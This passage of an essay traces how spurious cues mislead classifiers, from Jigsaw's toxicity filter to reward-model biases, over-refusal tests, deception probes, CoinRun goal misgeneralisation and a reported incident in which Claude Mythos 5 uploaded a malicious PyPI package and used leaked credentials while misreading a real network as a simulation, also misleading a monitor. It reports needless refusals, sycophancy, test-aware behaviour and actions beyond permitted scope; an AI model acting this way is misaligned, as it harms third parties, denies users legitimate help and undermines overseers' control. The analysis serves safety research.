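Mendon-Plasek accepts that the additional data achieved the technical result the developers wanted, but he objects to how they understood the problem. He argues that early pattern recognition researchers came to see learning from examples as a way to settle social questions as well as technical ones. On this view, Jigsaw treated a dispute about whose remarks drive whom out of a discussion as a question of whether the sample contained enough comments of the right kind.

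The developers can reply that their method measurably reduced an error that nobody defends. It needed no personal data about commenters and almost no new labelling, and it lowered AUC on ordinary comments by only 0.001. Dixon and colleagues also claimed less than Mendon-Plasek's criticism might suggest. They called the method a first step and distinguished a biased score from an unfair outcome. If a website deletes high-scoring comments, a biased score harms people who write about being gay, but if moderators review those comments first and then publish them, their comments may appear sooner than everyone else's.

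For "I am a gay man", the developers have the better case, because the right answer is not in dispute and the classifier had been trained on too few examples of it. But Mendon-Plasek is right that the repair contains a social judgement. He reports that the developers justified the added data as bringing the training set closer to social reality. Dixon and colleagues' procedure instead moved it away from the actual talk pages, where, by their own counts, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. They added encyclopedia text until the word was no more associated with toxicity than any other. In effect, they decided that naming a group should not count against a comment. That is a good rule for a public forum, but it comes from the forum's purpose, as MacKay's principle of a pattern for an agent would require, and no sample could have supplied it.

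To handle reclaimed slurs, a filter needs information about context as well as a rule. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that any successor to Perspective accept details of who is speaking, who is the target and what was said before, and that it report when these are missing. They also acknowledge that a filter that uses information about whether an author is gay or Black has to hold personal data that could seriously harm people if it leaked.

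## Misread cues in training and monitoring language models, 2021 to 2026

A comment filter that relies on a spurious feature misclassifies comments that contain it. The damage can be greater when developers use a classifier to train another model, because training pushes that model towards whatever the classifier scores highly, even when the score is wrong. Developers train language models this way, using a reward model that has learned from human or AI judgements to score answers. They also use classifiers to restrain finished models, for example by blocking requests or flagging dangerous actions.

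### How training magnifies a scoring error

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. Developers then adjust the language model to earn higher scores without moving too far from its original behaviour. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the best possible result of this training as

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/β),

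where a smaller β allows the model to move further.

Suppose a model formats 20% of its answers as lists, and the reward model mistakenly gives every list one extra point regardless of quality. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a list by e², or about 7.4, so lists make up 65% of answers after training. With β = 0.2, they make up 97%.

A held-out test of the reward model would not reveal how far the error spreads, because it would use answers written before this training, and the training itself shifts the distribution of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed collection of answers can always distinguish a successful correction of a reward model from one that moves the problem to another feature or makes answers worse. This is true even if the tester knows the real quality of every answer. To tell these outcomes apart, the tester has to examine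 what the language model produces after training.

### Reward models that favour length, lists and agreement

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature to find out which features sway reward models. A language model rewrote an answer to make it longer, vaguer, more technical, more flattering or more like a list. Because rewriting also changes other things about an answer, the researchers had the model rewrite the result to undo the intended change, then compared the two rewritten versions. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

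The four reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. A strong preference for a feature is not in itself an error. The models chose the list 89.5% of the time, but people also preferred lists, and the models disagreed with them in only about 15% of those cases.

The reward models' preferences probably came from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. In the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices, so the models relied on these features much more than people did.

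Later reward models have some of the opposite faults. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions, each with a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a long correct answer. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove that preference, penalised long answers and sometimes chose a wrong answer over a long correct one. Accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty.

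Fein and colleagues measured agreement with users by keeping only questions that each reward model had answered correctly, then adding a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward models favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

The three groups also tested remedies.

| Remedy | Improvement | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training pairs in which the worse answer has more of the suspect feature (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% | Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery |
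| Removing a feature's direction from the reward model's internal activations (Fein and colleagues) | Less bias for length and for expressions of uncertainty | Accuracy on a general test of reward models went from 70.1% to 69.3% for length and did not change for uncertainty |
| Subtracting points for length while training the language model (Lamparth and colleagues) | Average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words) | Accuracy on factual questions fell from 56% to 41% |

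Fein and colleagues' method could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Whether agreement is right depends on the rest of the conversation, much as the effect of "not" in a film review depends on the words around it. Removing a feature everywhere suits length better, because padding a correct answer does not make it wrong.

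The length penalty did harm because the reward model still gave higher scores to answers that sounded confident, and dropping expressions of doubt is an easy way to shorten an answer. The language model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its accuracy fell. Training without the penalty changed neither, so the penalty was responsible. This result comes from one small model whose accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so the loss may differ in size in other models. But developers rarely check for such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature. Twelve measured an improvement in the trained model but did not track the other features it might have started to exploit.

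### Requests to "kill" a process

Training language models to refuse dangerous requests can also lead to over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. The more strongly developers train a model to refuse real threats, the more likely it is to refuse harmless requests like this one.

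Some of the cues are spurious. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the harmful part of requests used in safety training, leaving ordinary events or pleas for help. Models refused many of these remnants, though less often the more their wording differed from the originals. The harmless phrases had become cues because they accompanied harmful requests in training, much as "gay" accompanied insults in the Wikipedia comments. The word "kill" is different because it does affect a request's meaning, and a model that refuses to kill a computer process has failed to use the context.

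Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how single words affect refusals in eight openly available models. They took harmless requests that a model had refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. Single words therefore explain some of these refusals but far from all. In one model, adding an unrelated sexual, abusive or violent word to harmless requests raised refusals by 37 points more than adding a neutral word did. In nearly all of those refusals, the model treated the extra word as part of the request.

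The best-known test of over-refusal, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to "kill a process". In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on prompts from XSTest and similar collections in August 2026. Jordan reports that the models scored close to the maximum on the older collections. Developers have had XSTest since 2023, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with its kind of prompt.

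Many refusals now come from separate classifiers that providers run, which can block a request before the language model answers. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that such blocks stopped Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on almost every question in a test of diagnosing rare diseases. Only six answers got through, while three other models refused no questions. On *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate text environments, four Claude models refused between 41% and 80% of the items. The stated reason for 99.4% of these refusals was a restriction on cybersecurity content.

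A classifier can have a high refusal rate without relying on a spurious feature. By Chow's reasoning about how to weigh errors, a provider that considers one dangerous answer as bad as 1,000 needless refusals should refuse whenever the probability of danger is above about 0.1%. It will then refuse many harmless requests even if its probabilities are correct.

Better evidence comes from changing the wording of a prompt while keeping the decision the same. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain outcome came first. The order has no bearing on safety, but the filter does not output reasons for its refusals, so the researchers could not find the cause. Other companies' models can be just as sensitive to wording. In *RefusalBench*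 (2026), a test with biology prompts, a change of framing raised the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro from under 1% to 87%.

### Pairs of harmful and harmless requests

If a model's refusals depend too much on topic or wording, a developer can train it on pairs of requests that share topic and wording but differ in intent. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, aiming to have it refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. Like the builders of narrow reading machines, they designed for a particular use, since a civics tutor and a campaign office might need different boundaries between answering and refusing.

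Training only on refusals made the model give fewer unsafe answers but also refuse more safe prompts. In the strongest version, unsafe answers on three general tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, while refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 74%. A developer who measured only unsafe answers would have judged the training a success and missed the increase in refusals.

The researchers then added pairs, each with a harmful request and a harmless one on the same subject. They tested the model on 1,539 pairs from a separate source.

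| | Without pairs in training | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Harmful requests refused | 91.88% | 87.72% |

The pairs prevented 288 needless refusals per 1,000 harmless requests and let through 42 more harmful requests per 1,000. If harmless and harmful requests are equally common, this tradeoff is worthwhile unless one missed harmful request is at least seven times as bad as one needless refusal. Many developers would accept the tradeoff for political persuasion, but probably not for instructions on making weapons.

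### Probes and monitors that respond to wording

The words of a request or answer may be misleading, so researchers also look for signs of danger inside the model. A linear probe compares a weighted sum with a threshold, like the last step of a perceptron, but its inputs are the internal activations of a network that has already processed the whole text.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests use more than individual words. The probes clearly beat a words-only classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. But on a separate set of prompts, they lost much of this advantage and flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one data set also did not suit another.

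Detecting deception is harder, because a false statement may be a lie, a joke or a line in a play. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on misbehaving models, tested existing deception probes on models that made false statements without intending to deceive. The models were being openly sarcastic, playing a game of wrong answers, speaking as a medieval peasant, rehearsing a line or translating someone else's lie. The probes often had high false alarm rates, which suggests they were responding to falsehood or to the style of the scene rather than to an intention to deceive.

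The likely reason is that the training data did not separate lying from role-playing. A probe trained on true and false statements about cities never has to tell the two apart. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes on role-playing models and treats the probes as differing mainly in their training data, since all eight are linear.

One remedy is to restrict the probe to a few directions in the model's activations. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) used the directions along which activations varied when a model played harmful and harmless characters. Probes limited to these directions worked better on unfamiliar data sets than probes that could use all the activations. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) instead used a language model to choose directions that seem to represent behaviour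 rather than surface patterns. Both methods make the probe favour some features in advance, as Watanabe's theorem requires.

Monitors that read text can avoid the simplest mistakes. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a monitor called Arbiter that wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe XSTest prompts. But XSTest prompts are isolated requests, while a monitor of an AI agent has to read long records in which the agent explains its own actions.

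### An agent that ran past the coin

Reward models and monitors can mislead training by giving the wrong score. An agent can also learn the wrong goal when every score is right, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the standard example. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and must avoid monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

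The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned exactly the same reward. The stained sheets posed the same problem, but a reading machine that relies on the stain only gives a wrong label, whereas the CoinRun agent uses its other skills to pursue the wrong goal.

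Varying the coin's position in training made the mistake less common. In a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin at random within the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere in the level. This is easy to do in a game, but the designer has to suspect that position matters. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent that continued learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward there, pursued the coin correctly. That method needs access to the new setting but not to new labels.

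### Models that took the internet for a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

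The model had received plenty of evidence that these systems were real. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time and without the earlier context, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as coming from real systems, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the rest.

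This was a context failure because the model interpreted the same evidence differently depending on what came before it, and that context was wrong. A reading machine makes a similar mistake when it reads a clearly printed COAK as COOK because a strong expectation overrides the printed letters.

Misreading the evidence explains only part of what the model did. Anthropic replayed the incident from just before the model committed to the upload, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside the test environment about as often as before. It abandoned the original route to PyPI only after receiving an explicit message that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.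 Anthropic therefore attributes the incident to recklessness as well as biased reasoning. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack.

The incident alone does not show that Mythos 5 had learned a spurious feature. That would require evidence that a cue was correlated with reward in training and that the model relied on it. Anthropic found a candidate. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model may tend to assume a simulation when in doubt, much as the CoinRun agent headed for the right-hand wall. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was simulated, which was true in those episodes. But this became less common during training, and Anthropic did not identify a single root cause.

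The model's mistaken explanation also misled a monitor. Anthropic tested an automated monitor, itself based on a language model, on the record of the incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify them as having no real stakes. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not solve the problem, however. In another of the incidents, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had described it in its reasoning.

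### Where the comparison with early machines fails

Spurious features and context failures affect language models much as they affected character readers, but the consequences differ because early classifiers had a fixed task and did not act. Naming one letter did not change the next letter on the page, though some systems used earlier decisions as context for reading it. An agent's actions determine much of what it sees next, and its own record becomes part of the context. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems Mythos 5 was allowed to touch, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three further steps followed the reminder.

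Early machines also did not plan. A program that relied on a stain could not make one to improve its score, whereas Mythos 5 spent hundreds of steps trying to get an email address and a phone number to register with PyPI.

A reading machine read a given A the same way in a test as in use, but a language model can respond to signs that it is being tested or observed. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, but in 27% when the question said that the answer would stay private. In Anthropic's simulations of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models did so only when they correctly identified the environment as a simulation in their reasoning, so the results are weak evidence of what the models would do if they believed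 that the systems were real.

### Rewarding a model for giving up

Anthropic also tested a remedy that resembles the counterexample in Winston's lesson about arches. It made ordinary training tasks impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Each altered task looks much like the original, but the model should no longer persist.

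Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from halfway through this stage of training and compared two models trained from it, the released model and one trained on more of these tasks and others meant to teach appropriate limits. It scored biased reasoning in simulated tests from 1 to 10 (worst). The average was about 5.2 for the halfway version, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the model trained on the additional tasks.

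Early versions of the tasks existed before Mythos 5 was released. Anthropic left them out of the final version, partly because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy and partly because employees found the version without them much more usable. It now considers that decision a mistake and no longer believes the tasks were a major cause of the laziness.
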